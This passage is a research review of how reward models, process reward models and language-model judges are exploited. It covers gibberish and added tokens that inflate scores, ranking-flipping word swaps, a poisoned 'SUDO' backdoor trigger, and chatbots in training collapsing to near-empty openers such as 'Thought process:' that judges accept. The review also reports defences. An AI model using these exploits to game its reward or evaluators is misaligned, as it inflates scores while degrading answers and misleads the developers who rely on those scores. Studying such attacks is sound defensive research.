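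Yano and colleagues used six highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, then compared the scores of right and wrong answers. Right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had the larger variance, with one of the Skywork models as the main exception. Under this pattern, light tails can still lead to true loss. But unusually low scores also raise the variance, so a larger variance doesn't prove that wrong answers dominate among the highest scores. In some settings accuracy did fall as n grew, most often with the reward model RAMO-Llama3.1-8B.

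The tests by Gui, Shao and colleagues support this. The spread of a reward model's highest scores, measured without knowing which answers were correct, poorly predicted where a limit on n would help. Starling-7B, apparently the same model whose scores on Llama's text had looked normal, was one of the models that made programming answers worse even at best-of-2.

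## Gibberish that reward models score above good answers

Reward models usually give meaningless text a low score. In *Beyond Semantic Manipulation*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot to produce meaningless text that scores higher than good answers. They also scored random text, which serves the same purpose as the random noise in the image experiments.

Zhang and colleagues targeted two reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one built on the language model Llama 3.1 and one on Qwen3. The Llama version ranked first at the time on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models distinguish better answers from worse ones. For each of 100 test prompts, such as a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, they compared eight outputs with a reference answer by OpenAI's GPT-5. Each random string consisted of 2,048 tokens drawn uniformly from a chatbot's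 vocabulary.

| Text | Average score, Llama version | Beats GPT-5 answer | Average score, Qwen version | Beats GPT-5 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| GPT-5 answer | +17.48 | | +8.12 | |
| Gibberish from the search | +33.64 | about 98% | +16.86 | about 98% |

Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise the chatbot's scores, but scrambled its output in a fixed way before it reached the reward model, so writing sensibly gave the chatbot no advantage. A second search against the Qwen version used a different scrambling and produced gibberish that averaged +14.81 and outscored the GPT-5 answer 93% of the time. The strings that scored well on the Qwen version mixed Chinese phrases, short Arabic words and bits of code. Those that scored well on the Llama version were mostly word fragments and reserved tokens, which have no ordinary meaning.

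Unfamiliar input alone doesn't explain the high scores, because the random strings are also very far from ordinary text and they scored badly. The scrambling doesn't explain them either, since the chatbot's scrambled output scored about −17 with the Llama version before training. Luck is also not the explanation. The best of eight random strings averaged −2.33 with that version, only 1.1 above the mean, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.8. The search ended almost 50 standard deviations above the random mean, which no feasible best-of-n search over random strings would reach if their scores are even roughly normal.

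The comparison is looser than the one with images, where the noise and the chosen change could have exactly the same length, because the searched strings are highly repetitive and favour certain tokens, while the random strings do neither. Repetition alone wasn't enough to produce a high score. When Zhang and colleagues cut the strings to fewer than 1,024 tokens, both reward models gave them low or negative scores. The Llama version gave about +7 at 1,792 tokens, well below the average for GPT-5, and more than +30 at the full 2,048. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a failure that depends on length. But the search only used scores for complete strings, so cutting off the ending may have removed something the high score depended on.

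Length may also explain why an earlier search found more meaningful strings. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The smallest model's top answers included "LOVE", "felicity" and "wonder". A gradient search for longer answers, up to a few dozen tokens, found ungrammatical strings that were still recognisably about love or the subjectivity of the question. Strings of program code scored lowest. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, code fragments appeared in some of the highest-scoring strings, but those strings were far longer and the reward models were different.

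### The size of the search

These results don't show that a small search would find such text. Zhang and colleagues used a large query budget, training the chatbot for ten passes over 10,000 prompts with eight outputs per prompt each time, for a total of 800,000 scored strings. Against the Llama version, the average score rose only slowly during the first 500 of about 1,500 training steps. Their training objective penalises KL but doesn't cap it, so the search had no fixed KL budget. A tight KL limit would probably have kept the chatbot away from these strings, since producing text this improbable requires a large KL divergence.

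The scrambling also gave the search more freedom than a chatbot has in ordinary training, where its output is converted to text before the reward model scores it. Converting tokens to text and back doesn't always return the same tokens, so some of the winning strings may be impossible to reach in ordinary training. The experiment does show that very high-scoring gibberish exists for two strong reward models, and that a search can find it using only the scores.

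If a chatbot gave users this gibberish, its reward scores would be inflated and its answers would be less useful than almost any from the base policy. A developer would notice the problem after reading a single output.

### An attacker with a second reward model

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, kept the attacker much closer to ordinary writing. They started with a normal chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and gave its answers to the reward model as text. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the chatbot for answers that the target reward model scored well and a second reward model scored badly.

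Call the two scores R₁ and R₂. If R₁ was above the average that the base policy achieved on the same prompt, the attacker received

R₁ − λR₂

Otherwise it received R₁ minus a constant large enough to make that outcome always worse. The team tried values of λ from 8 to 12. To see why λ should be so large, write each score as the true value V plus that model's error, X₁ or X₂. Then

R₁ − λR₂ = X₁ − λX₂ − (λ − 1)V

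With λ = 1, the true value cancels and the attacker looks only for answers on which the two models disagree, which may be good answers that one model rates higher than the other. With λ = 10, every point of true value that an answer loses raises the attacker's objective by nine points. The second model thus gives the attacker its independent evidence about true quality. Consistent with this explanation, giving the two models equal weight cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 16%.

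Disagreement is a poor guide to quality in ordinary answers. In a test that used a third, larger model as a stand-in for the true value, the correlation between disagreement and true value was only −0.05 for the base policy's answers, compared with −0.70 for the attacker's answers, where disagreement was much larger.

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models and had four people judge 50 pairs of answers for each method. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the answer that people considered worse. For comparison, the team trained a chatbot against the reward model in the ordinary way, but for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

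| Reward model | Attacker's success rate | Success rate of ordinary training run too long |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 79% | 18% |

The gap was wider in the test where a larger model supplied the true value. In that test the team also used a stricter standard, which an answer met if the target scored it above the base policy's average but its true value was at least 1.96 standard deviations below that average. On new prompts, the attacker's answers met this standard every time, and the overtrained chatbot's met it about 1% of the time. The overtrained chatbot's answers were often good, with quirks such as excessive formatting.

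This supports Maxwell's view that an attack is weak evidence of where ordinary optimisation will lead. Training the attacker took about as much compute as training an ordinary chatbot, so the difference came mainly from their different objectives. The comparison favours the attacker somewhat, because in the stricter test it had four attempts at each prompt and the team kept the one with the most disagreement.

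Each reward model had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave high scores to answers without punctuation. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model overrated long answers with nonsense in the middle. Attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other.

Under a small KL budget, some of these errors are more worrying than pure gibberish. If the base policy repeats the prompt once in 10,000 answers, raising that rate to one in ten requires a KL of only about 0.6 nats, roughly the same as best-of-4.

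### Training on the attacker's answers

Bukharin and colleagues used the attacks to repair reward models with 8 billion parameters. They kept the attacker's answers that the target scored above the base policy's average and on which the two reward models disagreed unusually strongly. They paired each one with an answer from the base policy that the target had scored above average, and labelled the attacker's answer as worse. This needed no new human judgements, but it relied on nearly all the attacks being bad answers.

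They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. Then they trained a new attacker against that model, added its answers to the data, and retrained the reward model. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. When they added more than about 1,000 examples, the chatbots trained later were worse, perhaps because the attacker's answers were too alike and the reward model overfitted to them.

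When the team trained chatbots against the repaired reward models, quality stayed above its starting level for two to three times as many steps as with conventional ones. In the test that treated a larger model's scores as the true measure of quality, peak quality improved only slightly, and the main benefit was that quality no longer fell much afterwards. The repaired model also did slightly better on an ordinary benchmark, scoring 84.0% compared with 83.3%. The process took 672 GPU-hours, three times the 224 needed for conventional training.

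A defence that takes less compute trains the reward model to rank answers to unrelated prompts as worse, which avoids searching for bad answers. Bukharin and colleagues found this surprisingly effective, but training on the attacker's answers kept quality stable for longer. The gap was smaller than in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment with images of digits, where training on randomly altered images hardly helped.

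### Whether a different search would still succeed

The attack failed after two rounds, which shows that the repaired reward models resist one kind of attack. This attack started from a particular chatbot and relied on a second reward model to recognise bad answers. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss an answer that both models overrate.

The attack by Zhang and colleagues needs no second model and finds strings that a normal chatbot would almost never write, so there is little reason to expect 1,000 mostly text-like examples to cover them. But they attacked different reward models and left adversarial training to future work, so nobody knows whether the repaired models would resist the attack. Their result casts doubt on any claim of general robustness, but not on the finding that chatbot training stayed stable for longer.

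Evidence on whether defences carry over to other attacks is mixed. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested several kinds of adversarial training against several attacks. They point out that Bukharin and colleagues had not tried standard attacks on their repaired models. In one case, training against token swaps chosen with the model's gradient cut the success rate of those swaps from 95% to 68%, but plausible swaps proposed by a language model still succeeded 97% of the time, though they needed more edits. Training against inserted sentences also gave reward models some protection against swaps, but no method stopped any attack completely.

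*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2026), which covers models that check each step of a solution, also warns that a checker trained on a fixed set of mistakes tends to miss new ones, and instead trains the checker against an opponent. By contrast, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* that a detector trained on one type of task helped suppress exploits in others. They trained it to recognise exploitative answers from the reward model's internal activity.

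A reward model can be a better training target even if some attacks still succeed against it. Tamber and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with reward models that combined several defences, and with an ordinary one. A language-model judge preferred the chatbots trained with the defended reward models in about 46% of comparisons and those trained with the ordinary one in 39% to 43%, with the rest tied. The preferred chatbots also tended to have lower KL divergence from the base policy. The advantage was small, and the defended reward models probably still had weaknesses, since plausible word swaps succeeded 97% of the time against a smaller one with the same defences.

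## Reward models misled by a few added or changed tokens

The gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers replaced them entirely. An attacker can instead keep an existing answer and add or change a few tokens, which is more like slightly altering a photograph. The optimisation budget is then the size of the edit.

The size of an edit doesn't reliably show how much work it takes to find. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, an attacker can try every one-token addition by scoring 150,000 texts. There are about 10⁵¹⁸ ways to add 100 tokens, so an attacker searching among them needs some guidance, such as the reward model's gradient. But an attacker may also find a longer edit without searching, by guessing that a sentence praising the answer will raise its score.

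### Edits chosen without a search

*reWordBench* (2025) tests reward models on altered versions of the texts they normally judge. It uses 28 alterations, which *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes. Some follow templates that guarantee the meaning stays the same, while others imitate everyday variation and may change the meaning slightly. Even minor edits made the reward models much less accurate at picking the better of two answers.

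In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models, which score each step of a solution, under three levels of pressure: fixed rewrites, a gradient search for added tokens, and reinforcement learning. They tested two Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and a Qwen model with 7 billion. The Skywork models estimate the probability that the solution will succeed after each step, so the team used the last estimate as the score for the whole solution. The Qwen model is designed to find the first wrong step, so for that model they used the lowest step score.

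For the fixed rewrites, GPT-4o altered existing solutions, and the team compared the two 7-billion-parameter models' scores before and after. Rephrasing, padding, shortening or reordering the text lowered the scores by only 0.01 to 0.04 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is how a good scorer should behave, since the mathematics hadn't changed. Other edits should have lowered the scores a lot:

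| Edit | Average change, Qwen | Average change, Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Different numbers in the question, same solution | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Solution paired with an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these models detect fluent writing rather than valid reasoning. That seems too strong for the Qwen model, which heavily penalised wrong numbers and unfounded assumptions. Their claim that the Skywork model reliably penalises solutions to unrelated questions, while the Qwen model largely fails to, is also hard to reconcile with these averages. Skywork's mild response to an added assumption is easier to defend. In their example, the new sentence assumes that two numbers are greater than 20, but the calculation continues as before and could still reach the right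 answer.

Tamber and colleagues inserted single random sentences from Wikipedia and web pages into good answers. A reward model with 3 billion parameters scored the altered answer above the original for 2.33% of insertions. Models that search engines use were much more vulnerable. An irrelevant sentence raised a relevant passage's score 31.2% of the time with a retriever, which finds passages for a query, and 21.1% of the time with a reranker, which puts them in order.

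These figures count any rise in score, even one that doesn't change the ranking. For the search models, Tamber and colleagues also measured how often one insertion moved an irrelevant passage to first place. Inserting the user's query did this 4.3% of the time with the retriever and 3.1% with the reranker.

A 2.33% success rate is low for one random insertion, but a search can try many. If insertions succeeded independently and at the same rate for every answer, 100 tries would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one sentence that raised the score. Training the reward model on inserted sentences cut the rate to 0.03%, which would lower that chance to about 3%.

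### Searching for tokens to add

For the gradient search, Tiwari and colleagues collected flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, and looked for one sequence of tokens that would raise the scores of all of them. For the Skywork models, they added the tokens at the end. For the Qwen model, they put them between the question and the solution, because tokens after the first mistake would not affect its score for that mistake.

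A language model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. In one experiment, the search adjusted these numbers directly and found a single vector that substantially raised the small Skywork model's scores on a batch of flawed solutions. But a chatbot can write only real tokens, and such a vector need not correspond to one.

The main experiment therefore searched for real tokens. Each added position started with a spread of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, and the program adjusted them to increase

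average score − λ × (total entropy of the added positions)

The entropy is high when a position's probability is spread over many tokens and zero when it is all on one. The team gradually increased λ to push each position towards a single token. The search took 1,000 gradient steps on eight solutions. The team then added the same tokens to eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2025 contest, without searching again.

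| Model and solutions | No added tokens | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, used in the search | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.954 |
| Skywork 1.5B, new problems | 0.305 | 0.335 | 0.529 | 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B, used in the search | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 0.346 |
| Skywork 7B, new problems | 0.320 | 0.261 | 0.389 | 0.377 |
| Qwen 7B, used in the search | 0.658 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.437 |
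| Qwen 7B, new problems | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.282 | 0.245 |

The small Skywork model gave nearly perfect scores to flawed solutions that ended with 100 tokens found by a search. The added length doesn't explain this, because the score at the start of the search was 0.11, lower than with no added tokens, and random tokens also left the scores low. The tokens worked almost as well on new problems, so an attacker could run the search once and reuse the result.

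The same method had little effect on the larger Skywork model, whose score peaked at 0.352 on the solutions used in the search and 0.389 on the new problems. The method lowered the Qwen model's score on the solutions used in the search and, with 100 tokens, slightly lowered it on the new problems too. Edits of the same size, found with the same number of gradient steps, were therefore almost decisive for one model but useless or counterproductive for others.

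Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the small model failed because it matches patterns of fluent mathematical text, since the tokens the search found were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". They think the larger Skywork model is harder to exploit by adding tokens, probably because it spreads its information across more of the network. They note that the Qwen model scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step, so tokens that raise one step's score can lower another's and make the whole solution score worse.

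These explanations are plausible but untested, and the one about size doesn't hold for reward models in general. Tamber and colleagues attacked three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, which scores whole answers. Their gradient-guided token swaps succeeded 86% of the time against the model with 1 billion parameters, 68% against the one with 3 billion and 88% against the one with 8 billion.

The search may also have been too weak. After it added its chosen token, the Qwen model's score on the solutions used in the search fell from 0.658 to 0.355. Either every possible token lowers the score in that position, or the search missed better ones. Scoring all of the roughly 150,000 single tokens would show which is true and take little compute. Until someone runs such a test, the result shows only that this search failed to mislead the Qwen model, and another edit of the same size might still succeed.

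Adding a few lines of text to a chatbot's answers can also move its policy far from the base policy. Suppose the base policy gives each of the sequence's 100 tokens a probability of one in 1,000. A policy that added the whole sequence to 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence from the base policy of about 6.9 nats, as much as picking the best of more than 2,500 answers.

### Changing words until the ranking flips

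Tamber and colleagues measured how many edits it takes to reverse a reward model's ranking. They chose 100 prompts, each with one good answer and three bad ones, on which every reward model in the comparison had ranked the good answer first. They then edited each bad answer until it outscored the good one.

In each round, the search made 16 variants of each of 16 versions of the text, scored all 256 and kept the best 16. It ran for up to 512 rounds. The team tried crude edits (such as typos and duplicated words), token swaps chosen with the gradient, and plausible word swaps proposed by a language model. The table compares an ordinary reward model with one trained against a combination of crude edits, gradient-guided swaps, inserted sentences and small changes to the token vectors. The averages count a failed attack as 512 rounds.

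| Type of edit | Rankings flipped, ordinary model | Average rounds | Rankings flipped, defended model | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude edits | 93.3% | 98 | 62.7% | 276 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 95.3% | 94 | 64.7% | 272 |
| Plausible word swaps | 99.3% | 49 | 97.0% | 83 |

Each round adds about one edit, so flipping the ordinary model's ranking took roughly 50 plausible swaps on average. The search scored about 12,500 texts to find them. It needed only the model's scores and took about half as many rounds as the gradient-based search.

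Defensive training made every kind of attack harder. Much stronger training against gradient-guided swaps alone cut their success rate to 42%, but plausible swaps still succeeded 90% of the time. With the combined defence, average ordinary accuracy on two benchmarks fell only slightly, from 63.3% to 62.9%.

Some of these reversals may be partly justified. In one example, 195 plausible swaps lifted an answer to a harmful request above a refusal. The swaps left the first five steps of the harmful instructions intact but added warnings that the content was dangerous and illegal. A sensible judge might prefer the edited version to the original, though not to the refusal. Tamber and colleagues similarly note that even after the combined training, one plausible swap often raised an answer's score, but that many of these swaps may have been reasonable changes of wording.

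They also show how much the apparent strength of a defence depends on the search. In this test they made crude edits to passages scored by a retriever:

| Search | Most texts it can score | Success, ordinary retriever | Success, defended retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 128 rounds, 64 variants each | 8,192 | 72.2% | 9.3% |
| Up to 512 rounds, 256 variants each | 131,072 | 99.7% | 78.0% |

Tamber and colleagues warn that the weaker test gives a false sense of robustness. The 78% figure is the relevant one for a determined attacker, but 9.3% is more informative for an optimiser that can score only a few thousand texts, and the defence is useful in that case. The larger search also allowed four times as many rounds of editing, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a larger edit from that of a wider search.

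### Reversing a correct preference with one sentence

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes attacks that take far less searching. The researchers used pairs of answers from Anthropic HH, which contains human judgements of which answer is less harmful, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid common falsehoods. They kept the pairs that a reward model had ranked correctly and tried to reverse those rankings.

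One method added a warning to the better answer, such as "This response may be harmful or misleading", and praise to the worse one, such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users." It tried up to five prewritten pairs of sentences and stopped at the first that worked. The other method used the gradient to find the five tokens in each answer that most affected the difference in score, then asked GPT-4o to reword the text at those points without changing its meaning. It repeated this up to 15 times.

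| Reward model | HH, added sentences | HH, rewording | TruthfulQA, added sentences | TruthfulQA, rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama, 8B) | 36.0% | 41.0% | 85.0% | 63.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen, 4B) | 33.1% | 37.8% | 71.9% | 64.1% |
| Beaver-7B | 76.0% | 53.2% | 99.4% | 60.0% |

At least 33% of the correct preferences flipped in every case, after at most five attempts with ready-made sentences or 15 rounds of rewording.

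Researchers built a fourth reward model to study attacks planted during training. They poisoned a tenth of its training examples so that the word "SUDO" in a prompt would reverse its preferences. Adding that one word reversed 92.5% of correct preferences on HH and 96.9% on TruthfulQA, without any search. This is the smallest edit in the study, but it works only because the training data was poisoned.

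The results for ordinary models need some caution. Before any edits, the two Skywork models ranked only 28.4% of the TruthfulQA pairs correctly, and Beaver-7B only 14.4%, while guessing would get about half right. On HH, their accuracy was between 53% and 64%. Many of the correct rankings may have had narrow margins, which would make them easy to reverse. Some of the labels for wrong TruthfulQA answers may also be mistaken, because they came from an automatic comparison with reference answers.

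The added sentences may also change the true ranking, which the study assumes stays the same. A person could reasonably prefer an answer without a warning that it may be harmful. The method edits both answers, in opposite directions, whereas a chatbot in training can change only its own.

The praise is still a concern under a small KL budget. If 1% of the base policy's answers already ended with this praise, a policy that used it in half of its answers would diverge from the base policy by only 1.6 nats, less than best-of-16 sampling does. If the praise added nothing useful, any increase in score would be inflation, though the rest of the answer would suffer little harm.

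The researchers also tried to correct the errors using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained a small program to adjust the reward score based on these features. For the Llama-based Skywork model on HH, the program restored 81.3% of the preferences that added sentences had reversed, but only 20.5% of those that rewording had reversed. It restored 68.7% when the added sentences were not in its training data, and 17.8% when Claude did the rewording instead of GPT-4o. A stock phrase is apparently easier to detect and discount than many small changes of wording.

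### Training a chatbot to raise the step scores

The searches described so far in this section were all designed to fool the reward model. At their third level of pressure, Tiwari and colleagues instead trained a 1.5-billion-parameter chatbot in the ordinary way on the 2024 AIME problems, using a process reward model's score as the only reward.

The main result is a reward above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%. In the separate runs, the small Skywork model's score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With the Qwen model, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The chatbot had learned to write only an opening sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, similar to the near-empty answers that mislead some language-model judges.

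The Qwen model had resisted the search for added tokens, but that search could not change the flawed solution. Its score depends on the worst step, so extra text can't easily make up for a mistake. A chatbot, however, can avoid the mistake by leaving out the mathematics. Robustness to small edits of a given answer is therefore weak evidence of robustness to a policy that can write a different one.

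Both runs clearly inflated the score. It is harder to tell from accuracy whether they also caused true loss, since the chatbot solved almost none of these problems anyway. But an answer with no mathematics is worse for a user than an honest attempt that might contain some useful steps.

To find out what the small Skywork model had rewarded, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained chatbot's solutions to the 2025 problems without changing their mathematical content. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, depended on the wording. They attribute the rest to content, but because accuracy was so low, that part may not reflect better reasoning either.

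In the fixed tests, rephrasing lowered the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average. The two results come from models of different sizes, so they aren't directly comparable. But training against the score favours whatever wording raises it, so a reward model whose scores barely change under most rewording can still be vulnerable to the changes that training finds.

*VeriGate* (2026) reports the same pattern in another experiment, where process rewards rose quickly while the share of correct final answers stayed almost flat. It proposes training mainly on whether the final answer is correct, and using step scores only when that check gives the chatbot nothing to learn from, for example because all its attempts at a problem failed. The paper reports much less exploitation of the step scores with this method, though it requires problems whose final answers a program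 can check.

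## Language-model judges that reward nearly empty answers

The process reward model that gave full marks to a bare opening sentence had no correct answer to compare it with, but Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found much the same failure in a judge that was given the correct answer.

A language-model judge is a chatbot prompted to grade responses. Developers use such judges because a simple program often can't detect that two differently worded answers agree. Here the prompt contained a question, a reference answer and the response from the model being trained. The judge had to output YES if the response matched the reference answer and NO if it didn't. A YES gave the model a reward of 1 and a NO gave it 0.

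The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. During training, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence from the base policy surged. When tested on 5,000 new questions, the trained model answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of its responses correct.

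Nobody had searched for flaws in the judge, so an ordinary optimiser can find errors that Maxwell associated with attackers. The run inflated the score and also made the model worse, since the trained model answered practically none of these questions and the base model would have answered at least some.

### Ten short strings on five benchmarks

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such strings as complete responses. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. General-purpose judges were prompted to output NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each judge said YES, averaged over the ten strings.

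| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-72B | LLaMA3-70B | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject RLVR (general questions) | 51.4 | 66.2 | 10.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| NaturalReasoning (open-ended questions) | 62.3 | 76.6 | 20.2 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic) | 87.6 | 83.4 | 21.5 | 17.6 | 4.7 |
| MATH (high-school mathematics) | 78.7 | 87.7 | 17.5 | 6.3 | 25.6 |
| AIME (contest mathematics) | 54.0 | 89.1 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 28.2 |

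On the first benchmark, o1 and Claude 4 almost always rejected nearly empty answers, but neither did so on all five. Claude 4 accepted a single blank space as the answer to 58% of the MATH problems. Accuracy on ordinary responses did not predict this weakness. On VerifyBench, which tests how well judges compare responses with reference answers, Qwen2.5-72B was right 94% of the time and Claude 4 95%.

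Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution, ignoring the response. They noticed Claude 4 doing this occasionally. If this were the main cause, judges should make these errors less often on problems that are too hard for them. Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-4o and o1 do err less often on AIME than on GSM8K, but LLaMA3-70B and Claude 4 err more often.

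Removing the question from the prompt stops the judge from solving it. When Zhao and colleagues did this, Qwen2.5-72B's average error fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, but only to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning. These results support their explanation for mathematics, but how well the remedy works depends on the rest of the prompt. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) used a differently worded prompt that also left out the question, and Qwen2.5-7B still accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of the paper's mathematics problems. With Zhao and colleagues' prompt, the same judge accepted it on 12% of MATH problems.

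Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five verdicts didn't reliably help either. Across the five benchmarks, this lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average error from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

### What a natural exploit costs in KL

Gibberish found by search is so improbable under the base policy that producing it reliably requires a large KL divergence. "Thought process:" is more probable as a complete answer, because people and chatbots often begin a solution this way and the base policy only has to stop there. A policy that always writes a string with base probability p has a KL divergence of log(1/p) nats from the base policy, so a string that the base policy writes once in 10,000 answers requires about 9 nats. The sequence from the Starling experiment would require about 1,340. The table also covers policies that use the string only some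 of the time and otherwise behave like the base policy.

| Base probability of the string | KL if it makes up a tenth of answers | Half of answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 40 | 0.07 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6 | 3.9 | 9.2 |
| The Starling sequence (about 10⁻⁵⁸²) | 134 | 669 | 1,340 |

Lyu and colleagues sampled 174,760 responses to mathematics problems from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and looked for 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answer, including lone symbols and opening phrases with nothing after them. They found 19 such answers, or about one in 9,200, so one in 10,000 is a realistic rate for at least one chatbot. Each individual string must be rarer than that, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how often their base model wrote "Thought Process:" and stopped.

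A complete collapse onto such a string would therefore use about 9 nats, which is within the roughly 10 nats that OpenAI's reinforcement-learning runs typically reached before true quality began to fall. A cap of 2 nats would have prevented a complete collapse but still allowed the string in more than a quarter of answers.

The run had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, so a divergence of 9 nats reduced the reward by 0.09. The reward for a YES was 1 higher than for a NO before any rescaling, so the penalty could hardly have outweighed a large rise in the acceptance rate. Since the measured KL surged, an alarm or a hard cap on KL might have stopped the run in time, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test either.

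Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained chatbots against several language-model judges, by default without a KL penalty, because they hadn't found that adding one improved performance. But their main judges scored responses from 0 to 9 without a reference answer, and a KL penalty doesn't cap divergence. It is unknown whether a cap would have prevented the collapse onto "Thought Process:".

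### Why training preferred the empty answer

A KL penalty alone does not favour empty answers over correct ones. With a yes-or-no reward, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of every accepted answer to a question by the same factor, so accepted answers keep their base proportions. Suppose the base policy solves a problem 20% of the time and writes a bare opener that the judge accepts 0.01% of the time. The opener then makes up about one in 2,000 of the optimal policy's accepted answers, however weak the penalty. Best-of-n sampling also keeps these proportions if it chooses at random among accepted answers.

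Reinforcement learning departs from this ideal because it changes one set of parameters for all questions. A correct answer usually earns a reward on only one question, while the same opener can earn one on thousands. On a question that the base policy can't solve, the opener may be the only answer the policy writes that the judge accepts.

Lyu and colleagues' experiments fit this account. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter chatbot with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On hard problems, the judges accepted only about a fifth of the early answers, so an accepted exploit scored further above its group's average and influenced training about 2.6 times as much as one on easy problems. Across 12 pairs of runs that differed only in problem difficulty, the chatbot learned an exploit only on the hard problems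 in seven pairs, and only on the easy problems in none.

Without help, though, the chatbot didn't learn any exploit within 300 training steps, even with no KL penalty. Each step used 256 responses, so at one in 9,200 the whole run would contain only about eight empty or manipulative answers. Lyu and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the chatbot on examples that included the strings. They could then predict which string would take over from its exposure, the expected number of rewarded uses per step:

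exposure = 256 × (how often the chatbot writes the string) × (how often the judge accepts it)

One chatbot wrote only "{" in 2.5% of its answers and "Thought process:" in 0.7%. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted "{" 69% of the time and "Thought process:" 86% of the time. Their exposures were 4.3 and 1.5 respectively, and "{" took over first, by step 40, even though the judge accepted "Thought process:" more often. "Thought process:" later replaced it, because by then most answers were "{", which had a lower acceptance rate.

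In all 12 main runs where the chatbot learned an exploit, the first string it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone correctly predicted that string in only six of them. No string with an exposure below 1.92 took over in these runs. The unmodified chatbot's exposure would be about one-seventieth of that value even if the judge accepted every such string.

How often the base policy writes a string thus determines both how soon training can find it and how far, in KL, the policy must move to exploit it. Testing the judge alone can't measure that frequency. But Lyu and colleagues planted the exploits themselves and used one small chatbot, so developers can't use their threshold to decide when another model is safe. Zhao and colleagues saw the collapse without planting an exploit. Their run wasn't vastly larger (about 120,000 responses, compared with 76,800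 in each of Lyu and colleagues' runs), but their pretrained model may have stopped after an opener more often than a chatbot does.

### Repairing the judge

Zhao and colleagues repaired the judge by training it on examples of openers to reject. They started with 160,000 graded responses that another team had used to train a judge. They had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 of the questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labelled it NO. A typical example is only a statement that "we need to find" some quantity. None of the ten test strings appeared in the new examples.

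They used the combined data to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. Across all ten strings and five benchmarks, the smaller repaired judge output YES 0.1% of the time and the larger one 0.8%. The highest rate for any string on any benchmark was 5.4%. The smaller judge's agreement with human graders was 0.90, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.91 for the judge trained without the extra examples.

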